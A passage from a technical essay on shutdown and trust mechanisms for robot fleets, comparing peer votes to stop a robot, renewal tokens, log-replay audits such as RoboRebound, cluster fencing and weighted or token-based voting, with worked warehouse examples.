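The gate brakes the robot on the fifth vote whether votes last ten seconds or an hour, so a longer window does not delay the shutdown. The delay comes from waiting for five peers to detect the danger and for their messages to arrive. At 8 metres per second, robot 10 covers 32 metres in the four seconds between the first detection and the fifth. If the last message takes half a second to arrive, the robot travels another 4 metres. Braking adds 8 more, so it stops 44 metres from where it was at the first detection.

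Lowering the threshold to three would shorten this distance by 16 metres if the third detection came after two seconds, but it would also make false shutdowns more likely. The gate could also respond in two stages, slowing the robot to 1 metre per second on the first vote and stopping it on the fifth. With the same delays and brakes, robot 10 would then travel about 14 metres instead of 44.

If no further votes arrived, the speed limit would end with the window, so an isolated mistake would slow a healthy robot for a few seconds. However, a single compromised robot could slow the whole fleet by constantly accusing everyone. The gate would also have to control speed, which would make it more complicated than a switch that cuts off commands.

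### SWIM and Lifeguard

Software that manages groups of servers already uses a similar intermediate stage. SWIM, a protocol from 2002, tracks which computers in a group are working. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, describe how it works and how they improved it at HashiCorp, whose customers run it in groups of more than 6,000 machines. When a machine fails a check in SWIM, the group excludes it, which means the group stops relying on the machine but does not switch it off.

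In each round, which lasts a second in HashiCorp's version, every member sends a short message to one other member and waits half a second for a reply. If none comes, it asks several others to try reaching that member. If they get no reply either, it marks the silent member as a suspect and tells the group. The suspect can clear itself by announcing that it is alive. If the announcement doesn't arrive before a timeout, the group declares the suspect failed.

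The timeout gives a slow machine time to answer, but Dadgar and colleagues found that healthy machines were still excluded. Often the machine reporting the failure was so overloaded that it did not process the replies in time. They reproduced the problem with 100 virtual machines in a commercial data centre. Overloading four of them led healthy machines to declare other healthy machines failed hundreds of times.

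In Lifeguard, each member adjusts its waiting times to its own condition. It keeps a score from 0 to 8, which rises when its checks fail or when it has to refute a suspicion about itself, and falls when a check succeeds. It multiplies its waiting times by the score plus one, so a member in poor condition may wait 4.5 seconds for a reply instead of half a second.

Lifeguard also changes how long a suspicion lasts. The timeout starts at a long value, Max, and falls towards a short one, Min, as other members independently report the same suspicion:

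timeout = max(Min, Max − (Max − Min) × log(C + 1) / log(K + 1))

In this formula, C is the number of independent confirmations so far, and K, normally three, is the number that reduces the timeout to Min. The timeouts below are for a group of 128 members with the settings used in the main tests.

| Independent confirmations | Timeout |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 seconds |
| 1 | 37 seconds |
| 2 | 21 seconds |
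| 3 or more | 11 seconds |

The confirmations shorten the timeout because an accuser that is receiving messages promptly would also have received an announcement from the suspect. An overloaded member receives few confirmations, so it keeps waiting. The first confirmation shortens the timeout the most because it is the first sign that messages are getting through.

To measure the benefit, Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 members on one machine and repeatedly blocked the messages of 1 to 32 of them, for an eighth of a second to 33 seconds at a time. They counted how often any member declared that an unblocked member had failed, and repeated each test ten times.

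| Version | False failures reported by all members | False failures reported by healthy members | Median time to detect a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIM | 339,002 | 1,326 | 12.44 seconds |
| SWIM with the adjustable timeout | 10,174 | 89 | 12.42 seconds |
| Full Lifeguard | 5,193 | 25 | 12.45 seconds |

The adjustable timeout accounts for most of the improvement and has almost no effect on the typical detection time. The slowest detections took longer, as the time needed for a member to first detect 99.9% of failures rose from 19.4 to 21.2 seconds. With the shortest timeouts tested, the median detection time fell to about 6.6 seconds, and healthy members still reported less than a third as many false failures as under SWIM. But the total number of false reports was only 2% lower, because the blocked members kept accusing others nearly as often as before.

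A robot fleet could borrow the idea that an accuser should check itself first. If robot 3 has just accused four different robots in a minute, its scanner is more likely to be at fault than all four of them, and the robot should hold back its next vote. The timeouts are far too long for shutdowns, since robot 10 would cover about 100 metres in 12.4 seconds. An accused robot also shouldn't be able to clear itself by announcing that it is alive, as a server can. That announcement largely settles whether a server has crashed, but a hijacked robot can send one while driving at someone. The tests did not include lying members, and three compromised robots could supply all the confirmations needed for the shortest timeout.

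### Fencing

Server clusters also have a form of actual shutdown, called fencing, for machines that have lost contact with the group but may still be running. *Why Is Fencing Necessary?*, from ClusterLabs, the project behind the cluster software Pacemaker, explains the danger of assuming that a silent machine is down. If it is still working, two machines may run the same database and corrupt the data, a situation known as split brain.

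The cluster therefore makes sure that the silent machine can do no harm before another one takes over its work. According to Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux for such clusters, an external device either cuts off the machine's access to shared resources or forces it to restart. Cutting off access is a form of exclusion, while a forced restart is closer to a shutdown. Like an actuator gate, the device can do either without the cooperation of the machine's own software.

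When a network failure divides a cluster, each side stops receiving messages from the other. Both sides would then have reason to fence each other, so the software needs a rule for which may act. The usual rule requires a quorum of more than half of all machines, as Red Hat's *Configuring cluster quorum* describes. A cluster of six needs four, so both sides cannot have a quorum at once. Red Hat's *Fencing delays* adds that only a group with a quorum will start fencing. By default, a group without one stops its own services.

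When the machines in a two-machine cluster lose contact, neither has a majority. Such clusters therefore often let a single surviving machine continue and fence the other. SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain (COROSYNC,PACEMAKER)* (2017) reproduces the logs of a case where this went wrong. At 15:17:40 each machine recorded the other as lost, and a second later each scheduled the other for fencing. The data survived, but all services went down.

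A machine that sends its power-off command slightly before the other can still be shut down. Bobic (2010) pointed out in *Starter Cluster / GFS*, a mailing-list discussion, that several seconds can pass between the command and the loss of power, which gives the other machine time to send its own. Bobic called this mutual shutdown quite common when two working machines lose contact, while LINBIT's *2-node Pacemaker Clusters*, last updated in 2026, calls it rare. Both may be right, because most failures leave only one machine running.

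The standard remedy is to make one machine wait before it fences the other, meaning switches it off. SUSE suggests a random delay, such as one of up to 20 seconds. If both machines draw such a delay and switching off takes three seconds, there is still a 28% chance (1 − (17/20)²) that both send the command before either is off. Fixed delays are safer, such as none for one machine and 36 seconds for the other. Red Hat also describes a delay that favours the machine running the more important services.

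LINBIT describes a further problem with restarting. A fenced machine can start up again while the network is still down, get no response from its partner and fence it. The partner then does the same, and the two keep restarting each other until the network recovers or an administrator intervenes. The software can prevent this by requiring the two machines to be in contact before either resumes work. A latch like the one on an actuator gate would also break the loop by keeping the first fenced machine off until someone reset it.

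### When a robot fleet splits in half

The same thing could happen in the warehouse if the robots voted against peers they could not reach. Suppose a radio failure separates robots 1 to 5 from robots 6 to 10. Each robot has five peers on the other side, and five votes are enough for a shutdown. Five is a majority of a robot's nine peers but only half of the ten robots, so each half can shut down the other.

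While the radio link is down, votes cannot reach the other side. But if the robots store undelivered votes and send them once the link returns, all ten gates could receive five votes almost at once, and somebody would have to walk to every robot and reset it. A short window would discard the oldest votes, but not those the robots had renewed just before the link came back. If the fleet sent votes over a separate safety radio, as many clusters do with power-off commands, the two halves could stop each other during the failure itself.

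A threshold of six would prevent this, because ten robots cannot form two separate groups of six. However, in the earlier example with two compromised voters, raising the threshold from five to six increased the chance of missing a dangerous robot from 2.6% to 15%. And if the fleet split into groups of six and four, the six could still stop four healthy robots.

Server clusters can tolerate such losses because the surviving machines take over the work and the data stays intact. Stopping four robots that have merely driven out of radio range brings no such benefit. A better design keeps the threshold at five and allows votes only for misbehaviour that a peer has observed, such as driving into the wrong aisle. A radio failure then produces no votes, though it would still stop a fleet that depends on renewal tokens once the last tokens expired.

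## Should silence from peers leave a robot running or stop it?

The gate on robot 10 acts only on votes to stop, so the robot keeps driving while its peers are silent. A gate could instead stop the robot unless enough peers keep approving it. If all nine peers always answered, stopping the robot on five votes against it would be the same as requiring five votes in favour to keep it running, because four opponents leave five supporters. The rules differ only when a peer doesn't answer, since a missing vote has the effect of a vote to keep running under the first rule and a vote to stop under the second.

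Peers can be silent because they are out of range, jammed, switched off or compromised. A hijacked robot that jams the radio around itself receives nothing from its peers, and neither does a healthy robot cut off by a steel shelf. Both keep driving if the rule is to keep running during silence, and both stop if the rule is to stop.

### Stay-alive signals

Stopping by default has a model in biology. Body cells carry a self-destruct programme and survive only while they keep receiving chemical "stay alive" signals. Biologists call this process apoptosis, or death by default. Sterritt and Hinchey proposed the same mechanism for software agents in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*. The mechanism's advantage is that nobody has to get a stop order through to a machine that may be ignoring orders.

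*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, by Xu, Huber and colleagues, describes a version they built for devices such as traffic lights and lift controllers. A protected timer resets the device unless it receives fresh tickets signed by a central server. After the reset, a small protected program checks the device's software and installs a clean copy if the server no longer accepts it. The server can therefore recover a device even when an attacker has full control of its software.

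The timer might run for a day, which is far too long for a hijacked robot. The design also assumes that attackers cannot block the network indefinitely. But a reset does not have to leave the device idle. Xu and colleagues suggest that a lift controller without a connection could start a simple backup program that runs the lift with its network functions off.

### Re-election

In the re-election scheme of Moore and colleagues, a sensor node gets approval from its neighbours instead of a server. It needs a new access token for each time period. The network's owner generates the tokens in advance so that each one is the hash of the next. Hashes are practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out a future token from an old one. To check the token for period 3, the neighbours hash it three times, which must give a starting value that they can verify.

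The owner splits each token into shares and gives them to the node's neighbours. With nine neighbours and a threshold of five, each period goes as follows:

1. The node asks its neighbours for their shares.
2. Neighbours that still trust the node send them.
3. With five shares, the node reconstructs the token and broadcasts it.
4. The neighbours check the token and continue to communicate with the node.

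A neighbour votes against the node by deleting its shares. Once five of the nine have done so, only four shares remain for each period, and the node can never produce a token again. Even an attacker who later captures all nine neighbours cannot restore the node. To punish the node temporarily, neighbours delete only the shares for the next few periods.

Re-election can take less storage than votes to stop, because only the node receiving the shares has to check them. For a network of 10,000 nodes with 60 voters per node and six periods, the formulas in Moore and colleagues' comparison give about 2,000 stored values per node for votes to stop and 730 for re-election. However, a node that has lost its support stays in the network until the current period ends, so re-election may need more, shorter periods. With 17 periods instead of six, re-election no longer takes less storage.

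Votes to stop require no messages until one robot accuses another, while re-election uses the same number in every period, whether or not anything is wrong. If each of the ten warehouse robots needed five approvals every ten seconds, it would send a request, receive five replies and broadcast a token each time. The fleet would send seven messages a second, or about 600,000 a day. Moore and colleagues conclude that votes to stop are more efficient when misbehaviour is rare, and re-election is more efficient when there are many attackers.

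They also designed a lighter version for nodes too weak to reconstruct tokens. Each node periodically broadcasts a "buddy list" of the neighbours it approves. It authenticates the list with a key that it reveals only in the next period, when nobody can use the key to forge a list. Neighbours compare the lists they receive, and each decides how much support is enough. A cautious node may drop a neighbour as soon as one other node leaves it off a list, while a relaxed one may keep any neighbour that two others still support.

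Buddy lists need no shares stored in advance, but they may work less well when many nodes move. A robot that has just driven into a new aisle would either have no supporters there or get support from peers that have no information about it. Both forms of re-election only exclude a node from the network, so a robot without a token could keep driving.

### Approval by replaying a robot's log

*RoboRebound*, by Gandhi and colleagues, stops the robot's motors as well, and it gives peers a way to decide whom to approve. Its goal, which the paper calls bounded-time interaction, is that a compromised robot can misbehave only for a short, fixed time before its own hardware disables it. Since robots have limited speed, a short enough limit often prevents serious damage.

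Each robot has two trusted chips. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and records every reading it passes on. The other sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. It records motor commands and ordinary messages, and also serves as the actuator gate. The main computer stores the full log, while each chip keeps only a running hash of its own records:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)

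Here dᵢ is the newest data, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ denotes concatenation. A chip issues its latest hash with an authentication code on request, so other robots can check the log against that hash.

To keep running, a robot regularly asks its peers to audit it. An audit of robot 10 by robot 3 has five steps:

1. Robot 10 sends a request stamped with the time on its actuator chip. It adds a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of its controller's state, and the log since then. It also sends the chips' authenticated hashes from the start and end of that log, and the tokens that approved the checkpoint.
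2. Robot 3 checks that enough different robots approved the checkpoint.
3. It loads the checkpoint into a copy of robot 10's control program and feeds in the recorded sensor readings and incoming messages. The program should produce exactly the motor commands and outgoing messages in the log.
4. It recomputes the hashes from the log and compares them with the authenticated ones.
5. If everything matches, robot 3's actuator chip issues a renewal token. Otherwise robot 3 ignores the request.

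The owner chooses f_max, the largest number of compromised robots that the fleet should withstand. The actuator chip on robot 10 must hold tokens from f_max + 1 different peers, none older than a set time T_val. If the chip has too few valid tokens, it erases its key, stops passing on commands and puts the robot into its safe state. To withstand two compromised robots in the warehouse, each robot would need three valid tokens.

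The design also keeps audits from overloading the fleet. Audit messages stay out of the log, because each log would otherwise contain copies of other logs and grow exponentially. Once a robot has enough tokens for a new checkpoint, it can delete the older log. The robot's actuator chip limits how often it can request audits, so a compromised robot cannot keep its peers too busy to approve one another.

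### Why a hijacked robot runs out of tokens

The design assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the chips or extract their keys, and so cannot forge tokens, requests or authenticated hashes. The attacker also cannot reuse a key from an earlier mission, because the chips accept only keys with a higher sequence number.

A hijacked robot 10 might instead try to falsify its log. If it deletes a motor command or invents a gust of wind to explain a swerve, the log no longer matches the chips' hashes, and finding a false log that does match would require breaking the hash function. Robot 10 cannot start from a false checkpoint either, because a checkpoint counts only if it is the state at power-up or has tokens from f_max + 1 robots. At least one of those robots is honest, and an honest robot approves a checkpoint only after a successful replay.

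If robot 10 leaves its log intact, the replay shows that its commands differ from those of the correct program, and honest peers stop approving it. Its accomplices can supply at most f_max tokens, one fewer than the robot needs to keep running. The older tokens from honest peers expire, so the robot stops no later than T_val after it first misbehaves.

That deadline also depends on the auditor checking that the log is up to date. In the published pseudocode, the request includes the chip's time, but the authenticated hash doesn't. Without a further check, robot 10 could misbehave and then pair fresh requests with a clean log that ends just before the misbehaviour. An auditor can catch this by comparing the amount of sensor data in the log with the time since the last checkpoint, or the designer can have the chip include the time in the hash.

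A threshold of f_max + 1 is enough only because honest peers running the same replay get the same, correct answer. Approval based on what peers see would need a higher threshold. Suppose both compromised voters approve a dangerous robot 10, and each of the seven honest peers fails to notice the danger with probability 0.1. With a threshold of three tokens, one honest mistake is enough to keep the robot running, so the chance that it keeps running is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. A threshold of five would reduce that chance to 2.6%, the same as if five votes were required to stop the robot.

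### Simulated robots and real chips

Gandhi and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, with 25 robots travelling as a flock to a destination in an arena 100 metres square. After 15 seconds, an attacker took over one robot and made it send false positions, as in the 125-robot simulation. Without the defence, the other robots were still staying away from the destination when the run ended at 150 seconds. With the defence, the compromised robot soon failed its audits and lost its tokens, and the others recovered their formation and finished roughly where they did in a run without an attack.

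Robots requested audits every four seconds in the standard settings. No healthy robot entered its safe state in any experiment. That is encouraging, but the arena had no obstacles, while a warehouse has steel shelves. The runs that measured overhead also usually lasted 50 seconds, and an eight-hour warehouse shift is 576 times as long.

The simulations also measured how much storage and bandwidth the audits use. Each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes a second. With f_max set at 3, each robot sends its log to four auditors, which takes about 26 kilobits a second, compared with less than 0.2 kilobits a second for the flocking messages. This is a small load for the simulated Wi-Fi link. In flocks of up to 324 robots, the load per robot levelled off because robots exchange data only with peers in range.

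The group measured the speed of the two trusted chips on its wheeled robot, SecBot. Their programs have only 106 and 145 lines of code, short enough for a person to check line by line. From the measured times, the group calculated that with ten peers in range and an audit every four seconds, the actuator chip would be busy at most 17% of the time and the sensor chip 6%.

The prototype shows that cheap chips can do the work, but no reported test included a real robot losing its tokens and stopping. SecBot also used a different radio from the simulated robots. Its buffer holds only 66 bytes, so a two-kilobyte audit message would need at least 31 packets. Voting to remove a robot has been tested a little more on physical robots. Zakir and colleagues ran four demonstrations with real robots, one for each combination of settings, starting with eight robots in a one-square-metre arena.

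### What a replay cannot detect

A replay shows whether the main computer followed its program, but not whether the robot is somewhere it shouldn't be. Suppose robot 10 enters the wrong aisle because a wheel sensor has failed. The sensor chip records the sensor's wrong readings, the program responds to them correctly, and every auditor issues a token. The same happens if all ten robots run the same faulty software, because the auditor's copy makes the same mistake. If a motor jams, the log contains the correct command even though the robot didn't carry it out. In all these cases, a peer with a laser scanner could detect a problem that the audit missed.

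Replay cannot replace votes based on observation. Replay is strongest against hijacking, where the attacker has changed what the computer does. Observation also covers broken hardware and bad software, but the peers who observe can make honest mistakes or lie.

Replay also requires a deterministic controller, one that always gives the same output for the same starting state and inputs. Gandhi and colleagues point out that many robot controllers are deterministic. Robots that plan with large AI models are harder to audit, since the model may answer differently the second time and the auditor would have to rerun it for every peer. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of attacks on such robots, considers large models too slow or expensive to check every rapid action. It recommends fast geometric checks for hard limits and slower model-based audits, with extra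 audits when something looks wrong. A fleet could issue tokens on the same basis, but the guarantee would then cover only what the fast checks test.

Another obstacle is that the warehouse robots need laser scanners, which produce more data than a €3 chip could easily process. A more powerful trusted device could handle it, but more complex devices are harder to trust, and Gandhi and colleagues note that a more powerful version of their device might need formal verification.

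### How long a token should last

A short token lifetime stops a hijacked robot sooner, but it also gives a healthy one less time to recover from a lost connection. Gandhi and colleagues do not give a value for T_val, except that it must be longer than the interval between audits. Suppose the warehouse robots request audits every four seconds and receive replies within one second. Suppose also that 1% of audit rounds fail to bring enough tokens, independently of one another. There are 21,600 rounds a day, so each healthy robot would stop needlessly at these rates:

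| Token lifetime | Failed rounds in a row that stop the robot | Needless stops per robot | Distance a hijacked robot may cover at 8 metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 216 a day | 40 metres |
| 9 seconds | 2 | 2 a day | 72 metres |
| 13 seconds | 3 | 1 in 47 days | 104 metres |
| 17 seconds | 4 | 1 in 13 years | 136 metres |

Braking adds another 8 metres. In the earlier example with five votes to stop, robot 10 travelled 44 metres, including braking. No lifetime in the table keeps the distance that short without causing too many needless stops.

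More frequent audits help with both problems. If the robots requested one every second and received replies within half a second, a lifetime of 4.5 seconds would allow for three failed rounds in a row. Each robot would then stop needlessly about once in three years, and a hijacked robot would travel at most 36 metres before braking. The robots would send about the same amount of log data, because each audit would cover a shorter stretch. The actuator chip would be busy about two thirds of the time in the worst case, so one audit a second looks feasible on the same hardware.

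Real failures are rarely independent, though. A robot that parks behind a steel shelf may fail every round until it moves, and once its tokens expire it can no longer move. The operator should measure how long robots lose contact during normal work and choose a token lifetime longer than nearly all of those gaps.

### Jamming, isolation and coalitions

Each default protects against some attacks and makes others easier. The table compares the warehouse's threshold of five votes to stop with a requirement of three renewal tokens, assuming two of a robot's nine peers are compromised.

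| Situation | Votes to stop | Votes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Someone jams the whole warehouse | Healthy robots keep working, but no vote can stop a dangerous one | Every robot stops |
| A healthy robot drives out of range | It keeps working | It stops when its tokens expire |
| The coalition stays silent | A dangerous robot keeps running unless five honest peers accuse it | A healthy robot stops unless three honest peers approve it |
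| Five compromised robots move around together | They can stop healthy robots one after another | They cannot vote a healthy robot to a stop, but they can keep one another running |

Jamming is the main weakness of stopping by default, because anyone with a jammer can halt the fleet without hijacking a robot. Vehicle networks face a milder form of this problem. In the heartbeat scheme of Scopelliti and colleagues, a healthy car that loses contact for longer than the set tolerance disables its own credentials when the next fresh message arrives. With their 30-second tolerance, slightly more than 30 seconds of jamming would trigger this. The car could still drive, whereas robot 10 would stop and block an aisle.

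A partial radio failure does less harm. If the fleet splits into two groups of five, each robot has four peers in range and can collect three tokens if at least three of those peers are honest. If it splits into groups of seven and three, each robot in the smaller group has only two peers, so all three stop.

Compromised robots could also try to cut off a healthy one from its peers by surrounding it. Gandhi and colleagues consider this unlikely to work, because radio signals usually reach past the nearest robots. They cite a drone experiment with near-perfect outdoor transmission at up to 20 metres. The risk is greater in a warehouse, where an attacker can wait until the target is alone between two shelves.

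One of Moore and colleagues' main objections to votes to stop is that a roaming coalition of compromised robots can shut down healthy ones if it is large enough to reach the threshold. Votes to continue prevent this, because compromised robots can withhold only their own approvals. But if there are more compromised robots than the owner allowed for, they can keep one another running. No robot can approve itself, so if each robot needs three approval tokens, a coalition needs at least four compromised robots to keep all its members running.

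A single hijacked robot may also drive away from the peers that saw it misbehave. If approval depends on what nearby peers have seen, the robot can then collect new approvals from peers that saw nothing. *RoboRebound* prevents this by having every new auditor ask for the robot's log since its last approved checkpoint. If peers vote to stop a robot instead, their accusations still count after it drives away, but only until the voting window ends.

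### Which machines should stop by default

Stopping by default suits machines that can stand still safely, do serious damage when they go wrong and nearly always have several peers in range. Wheeled robots in a crowded warehouse nearly fit this description. Gandhi (2024), in *Bounded-Time Detection and Recovery from Faults in Large-Scale, Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, cites a 2021 case in which crashed robots started a fire at an automated grocery warehouse in London, causing £35 million in damage. Replay might not have prevented the fire, since robots can collide without an attacker, but losses on that scale can justify many needless stops.

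Whether silence should stop a robot depends partly on how often healthy robots lose contact and how often a vote to stop would miss a dangerous one. If healthy robots lose contact 1,000 times for every dangerous robot the vote would miss, stopping by default is worthwhile only if a missed shutdown does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. Better radio coverage lowers that ratio, so an owner should improve the network before adopting renewal tokens.

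Running by default is better for machines that often work alone or cannot stop safely. Robots exploring a collapsed building spread out and contact one another only occasionally, so they would keep losing their tokens. If silence stopped drones flying over a crowd, a jammer could force the whole group to land at once. Protection against a hijacked drone should instead come from votes to stop and from a backup controller that can choose a landing place.

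The warehouse could combine the two defaults. If robot 10 has too few tokens, its gate would limit it to 1 metre per second, and five votes would stop it. A jammer would then slow the fleet without stopping it, and a healthy robot behind a shelf could drive slowly back into range. A hijacked robot could still move during jamming, but its low speed would give people more time to get out of its way or reach an emergency-stop button. The gate would have to be able to control the robot's speed, as it would for slowing the robot on the first vote.

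## Should some robots' votes count for more?

Whether peers vote to stop robot 10 or to keep it running, the gate has so far counted every peer equally. But one peer may have a new laser scanner and a clean record, while another joined the fleet this morning. Under a weighted rule, each voter i has a weight wᵢ, and the gate stops the target when the weights of the robots that have voted within the window add up to a threshold T:

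Σ wᵢ ≥ T

An ordinary vote is the special case in which every weight is 1.

### Two trusted robots among nine

Suppose the operator gives robots 1 and 2 a weight of 3 each and leaves the other seven peers at 1. The weights add up to 13, so a majority is T = 7. If robots 1 and 2 both vote to stop robot 10, they contribute 6 and need only one more vote. When robot 10 is a real danger, its peers can therefore stop it after three votes instead of the five needed with equal weights.

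An attacker can use the same shortcut to stop every other machine in the warehouse by capturing both trusted robots and any one of the others, whereas an equal majority vote would require capturing five. The weights also make it easier to protect a dangerous robot. If robots 1 and 2 stay silent, all of the other seven must vote to shut it down, because their combined weight is exactly the 7 needed.

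The operator can also require votes from at least five different robots, so that an attacker again needs to capture five. The table shows what this condition does and doesn't fix when two of the nine voters are compromised. It assumes, as before, that each honest peer independently accuses a misbehaving robot with probability 0.9 and a healthy one with probability 0.02.

| Compromised voters | False shutdown, T = 7 | False shutdown, T = 7 and five voters | Missed shutdown, T = 7 | Missed shutdown, T = 7 and five voters |
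|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary robots | 0.06% | 0.02% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| One trusted, one ordinary | 2.0% | 0.03% | 11% | 11% |
| Both trusted robots | 13% | 0.03% | 52% | 52% |

With equal votes and a threshold of five, the figures are 0.03% and 2.6% whichever two robots the attacker controls. Requiring at least five voters removes nearly all the extra false shutdowns but none of the extra missed shutdowns, because it can't make up for the weight lost when trusted robots don't vote.

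### How much better must a trusted robot be?

The table assumes that the trusted robots detect faults no better than the others. If they do detect them better, some extra weight makes sense, and the odds calculation used earlier for five votes gives the amount. When errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds that robot 10 is at fault by

P(vote | misbehaving) / P(vote | healthy)

For an ordinary peer, this ratio is 0.9 / 0.02 = 45. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so a vote's weight should be proportional to the logarithm of its ratio.

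A weight of 3 therefore requires a ratio of 45³, or about 91,000. A trusted robot that detects 90% of dangers, like the others, would have to accuse a healthy robot only about once in 100,000 episodes, compared with once in 50 for an ordinary peer. A robot that makes half as many false accusations as its peers should get a weight of only about 1.2. Few operators could measure an error rate of one in 100,000, so a weight of 3 nearly always overstates the benefit of a better scanner. These weights also don't account for the possibility that an attacker takes over a trusted robot and casts its vote, in which case the better scanner doesn't help.

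### Fixed roles, co-signers and seniority

The simplest way to weight votes is by fixed role. The operator writes each robot's weight into the signed list of voters that every gate holds, so no robot can raise its own. However, an attacker who obtains the list learns which robots are most worth stealing.

A stricter version requires certain robots to co-sign every removal. Zakir and colleagues call this multisignature voting and give the founding members as an example of a group that must jointly approve. If robots 1 and 2 both had to sign every shutdown, an attacker who controlled the other seven still could not shut down any robot. But robot 1 could then protect a dangerous robot by refusing to sign, or by being out of view at a charger. Zakir and colleagues also warn that co-signers can collude to approve harmful removals or block legitimate ones. Co-signing is better suited to deciding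 whether to revoke the keys of a robot that has already stopped than to braking, where every second matters.

Weighting votes by seniority gives more say to robots that have served longer. An attacker who brings in a new robot has to wait before its vote matters. Seniority doesn't protect against hijacking, though, because an attacker who takes over a robot with five years of service immediately gets the voting weight it has built up.

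### Reputation and records of accusations

Weighting votes by reputation makes a robot's influence depend on its past behavior. Zakir and colleagues describe schemes in which a robot gains reputation by providing accurate measurements, doing useful work or staying in the swarm without being voted out. They suggest letting reputation decay so that early members don't dominate forever.

Suppose a robot earns one point for each good day and loses 10% of its total every night. Its score levels off at about ten points, and after two months it has almost as much influence as a robot that has served for years. Zakir and colleagues also expect decay to stop robots from exploiting trust they earned by behaving well earlier. That may work in a sensing task, where one bad report does little harm. But a shutdown vote takes effect within seconds, and a robot with ten points still has nine the morning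 after an attacker takes it over.

The accusations against a robot can instead determine how much its vote counts. *A localized certificate revocation scheme for mobile ad hoc networks* (Arboit, Crépeau and colleagues, 2008) describes such a system for devices that relay one another's messages without fixed infrastructure. The scheme needs no central authority. Nodes watch their neighbours and send out accusations, which carry less weight if the sender has many accusations pending against it. Once the weighted sum of accusations against a node passes a threshold, the others revoke its certificate, which excludes it from the network.

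The discount resembles the one in LEAVE, the voting scheme for cars, and has the same weakness. Compromised robots can accuse honest peers so that those peers' votes against a dangerous robot count for less.

Hoeper and Gong (2009), in *Monitoring-Based Key Revocation Schemes for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, don't give accusations partial weight. Each node keeps its own table of who has accused whom. It counts a node's accusations in full until it treats that accuser's key as revoked, then ignores them. A few unproven accusations against a node therefore don't reduce the weight of the accusations it makes.

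The scheme does distinguish between accusations by how they reached the node:

- If a node has observed the misbehaviour itself, it revokes the target's key without waiting for anyone else.
- An accusation that comes directly from a trusted neighbour counts as one vote.
- An accusation that neighbours pass on from farther away counts only if enough trusted neighbours have reported on it, and the node then accepts the majority version.

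The last rule stops one lying neighbour from inventing distant accusers. Robots would not need the rule for this if votes were digitally signed, because they could check a relayed vote directly.

Even with all-or-nothing weights, a coalition large enough to reach the threshold can remove honest robots, and each removal makes the next one easier because there is one fewer opposing vote. In the warehouse, the operator could limit this by inspecting each stopped robot before taking it off the list of voters.

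### Tokens

A swarm can also make robots pay tokens to take part. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested this in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, with up to 24 small wheeled robots on a tiled floor 1.9 metres square. The robots had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. They kept a shared ledger and used a smart contract to manage the tokens. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that gives every robot the same result.

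The contract paid all robots a basic income at ever longer intervals. A robot had to spend tokens to submit an estimate. If the estimate was close to the swarm's current average, the contract accepted it and paid a reward. Otherwise, the robot got nothing back. Robots that always reported 0% therefore ran out of tokens and could no longer affect the result.

With nine of the 24 robots reporting false values, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Nine zeros would lower a plain average from 25% to about 16%, an error of 9 points. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation, with similar results. The robots that reported false values kept driving, since the scheme removed only their influence on the estimate.

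Weighting votes by tokens can also penalize healthy robots. In a ten-hour simulation with 18 honest robots, two earned far fewer tokens than the rest because the contract rejected their early estimates, which were based on only a few tiles. If tokens had decided voting weight, those two robots' votes would have carried less weight for hours because of a few unlucky readings.

Attackers can also learn the acceptance rule, because every robot can read the contract. The contract accepted any estimate within 10 percentage points of the average, so a robot that always reported 9 points below the average could collect rewards while dragging the result down. Zakir and colleagues showed in simulation that this strategy defeats the filter. They also started a swarm with half its robots reporting 0%, which lowered the average so much that the contract rejected the correct estimates of honest robots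 that joined later.

Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues weighted votes by tokens in *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*. Their robots searched for food sources and voted on whether each reported location was real. A robot staked a third of its tokens on each vote. The contract decided once robots holding two thirds of all tokens had taken part, and the side with more tokens won.

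The losers' stakes then went to the winners in equal shares. If three winners had staked 30, 10 and 10 tokens and the losers had staked 15 in total, each winner would get its stake back plus 5 tokens. Zhao and colleagues chose equal shares to keep wealth from concentrating, since splitting the 15 tokens in proportion to the stakes would have given the richest robot 9 of them. Their design assumes that coordinated attackers never control more than a third of the tokens. With more than a third, attackers could block decisions by not voting or mislead the swarm with matching false reports.

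Rewarding robots for voting with the majority may make the first robot to see a fault less likely to vote. If only robot 3 sees robot 10 turn into the wrong aisle and the others vote that nothing is wrong, robot 3 loses a third of its tokens even though it was right.

Zakir and colleagues also discuss quadratic voting, which limits the power of robots with many tokens by charging more for each extra vote. Casting k votes costs k² tokens, so a robot with nine tokens can cast three votes. The benefit disappears if an attacker can split those tokens among nine fake identities and cast nine votes.

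### Delegated and conviction voting

A robot with a poor view could lend its vote to a better-placed peer. Zakir and colleagues suggest such delegation for uncertain or newly added robots. These robots would share the reward if their delegate helped remove a bad robot. Zakir and colleagues expect robots to delegate to peers with reliable records. In a shutdown vote, delegation undermines the purpose of the threshold. If robots 4, 5, 6 and 7 lend their votes to robot 3, an attacker needs to capture only robot 3 to cast five votes. Even if robot 3 is honest, all five votes depend on one laser scan. A gate that accepts delegated votes should therefore count robot 3 as one voter towards the minimum of five.

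In conviction voting, a vote gains force the longer a robot holds it. At each step, its force grows by a fixed fraction a of the distance to its full weight w. After n steps it has reached

w × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

A vote gains force while the robot holds it and decays if the robot changes its vote. If a vote has a weight of 1 and its force closes 10% of the remaining gap to 1 each second, the force is 0.41 after five seconds, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after 20. The force never quite reaches 1, so a threshold of four requires at least five voters. Five robots that vote together take 16 seconds to reach it, and nine take six seconds.

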